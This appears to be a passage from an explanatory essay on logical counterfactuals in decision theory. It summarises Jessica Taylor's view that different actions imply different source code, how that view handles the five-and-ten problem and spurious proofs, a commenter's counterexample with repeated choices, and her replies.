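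However, nonrealism doesn't protect against spurious proofs, as Taylor says herself. The agent therefore needs something like the chicken rule, and Taylor accepts in the comments that Troll Bridge is then a problem. Nonrealism also makes it hard to say what an agent did wrong if it took the $5, because on this view there is no fact that it would have got $10 by taking the other bill. An observer with more time to think may also have settled a question that is still open for the agent, so the two can disagree about which implications are informative. Taylor held this view until shortly before she wrote the post, and she gives this relativism as one reason for moving away from it.

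She now prefers the idea that different actions go with different source code. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every series of observations an agent might make, and one piece of code can't produce two policies. If the robot had turned right after reading its code, it would have had a different policy and therefore different code, so it would not have read code X. The mistake was to imagine changing the action while keeping what the robot had read.

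This is close to Kocurek's reading of "my algorithm", extended to an agent that has seen its code. The drawback is that what the robot reads now depends on what it will do later. A commenter objected that the different code could still conflict with the history of how programmers wrote the robot's code. Taylor replied that the history would have been different too, and that the differences would eventually trace back to something like different random events, initial conditions or laws of physics.

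Taylor claims that this view solves the five-and-ten problem without a chicken rule. The spurious proof shows that the agent's actual code takes the $5. But the agent believes that if it took the $10, it would have different code, so the proof doesn't apply to that case. This claim seems right for a single choice.

The commenter thought the view would fail if the agent faced the choice many times. Suppose that going left has always paid 10 and going right 5. To evaluate going right, the agent has to imagine a version of itself that has seen these payoffs and goes right anyway. The most plausible world containing such an agent might be very different from the real one, and going right might pay 100 there.

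The commenter then sketched how this could trap the agent. The sketch uses a series of possible agents, each with a built-in exception. The Nth goes right whenever it has had at least N turns and has gone right on at most 1/N of them. The commenter also assumed that about a tenth of these agents live in worlds that pay far more than the real one. By about the tenth agent, we should expect to find a lucky one in a very rich world. Whenever the real agent has gone right on at most a tenth of its turns, the lucky agent would go right, so going left would prove that the real agent isn't the lucky one. The real agent therefore keeps going right about a tenth of the time and averages 9.5 a turn instead of the 10 it could have had. The commenter admitted to "playing fast and loose" with how such an agent might reason, since Taylor hadn't given an exact decision procedure.

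Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals are stranger still. If an agent turns right when left is obviously better, she argued, it is more likely not to be a pure optimiser than to be one whose code somehow produced the worse action. This is a good explanation of why the agent turned right, but the agent has to work out what it would get by turning right. A graph that changes only the agent's output gives the correct answer, 5, without explaining why the agent turned right. Taylor compared the case to Smoking Lesion and said she expected her approach to have a lot in common with EDT, because both treat the kind of agent one is as a consequence of one's policy.
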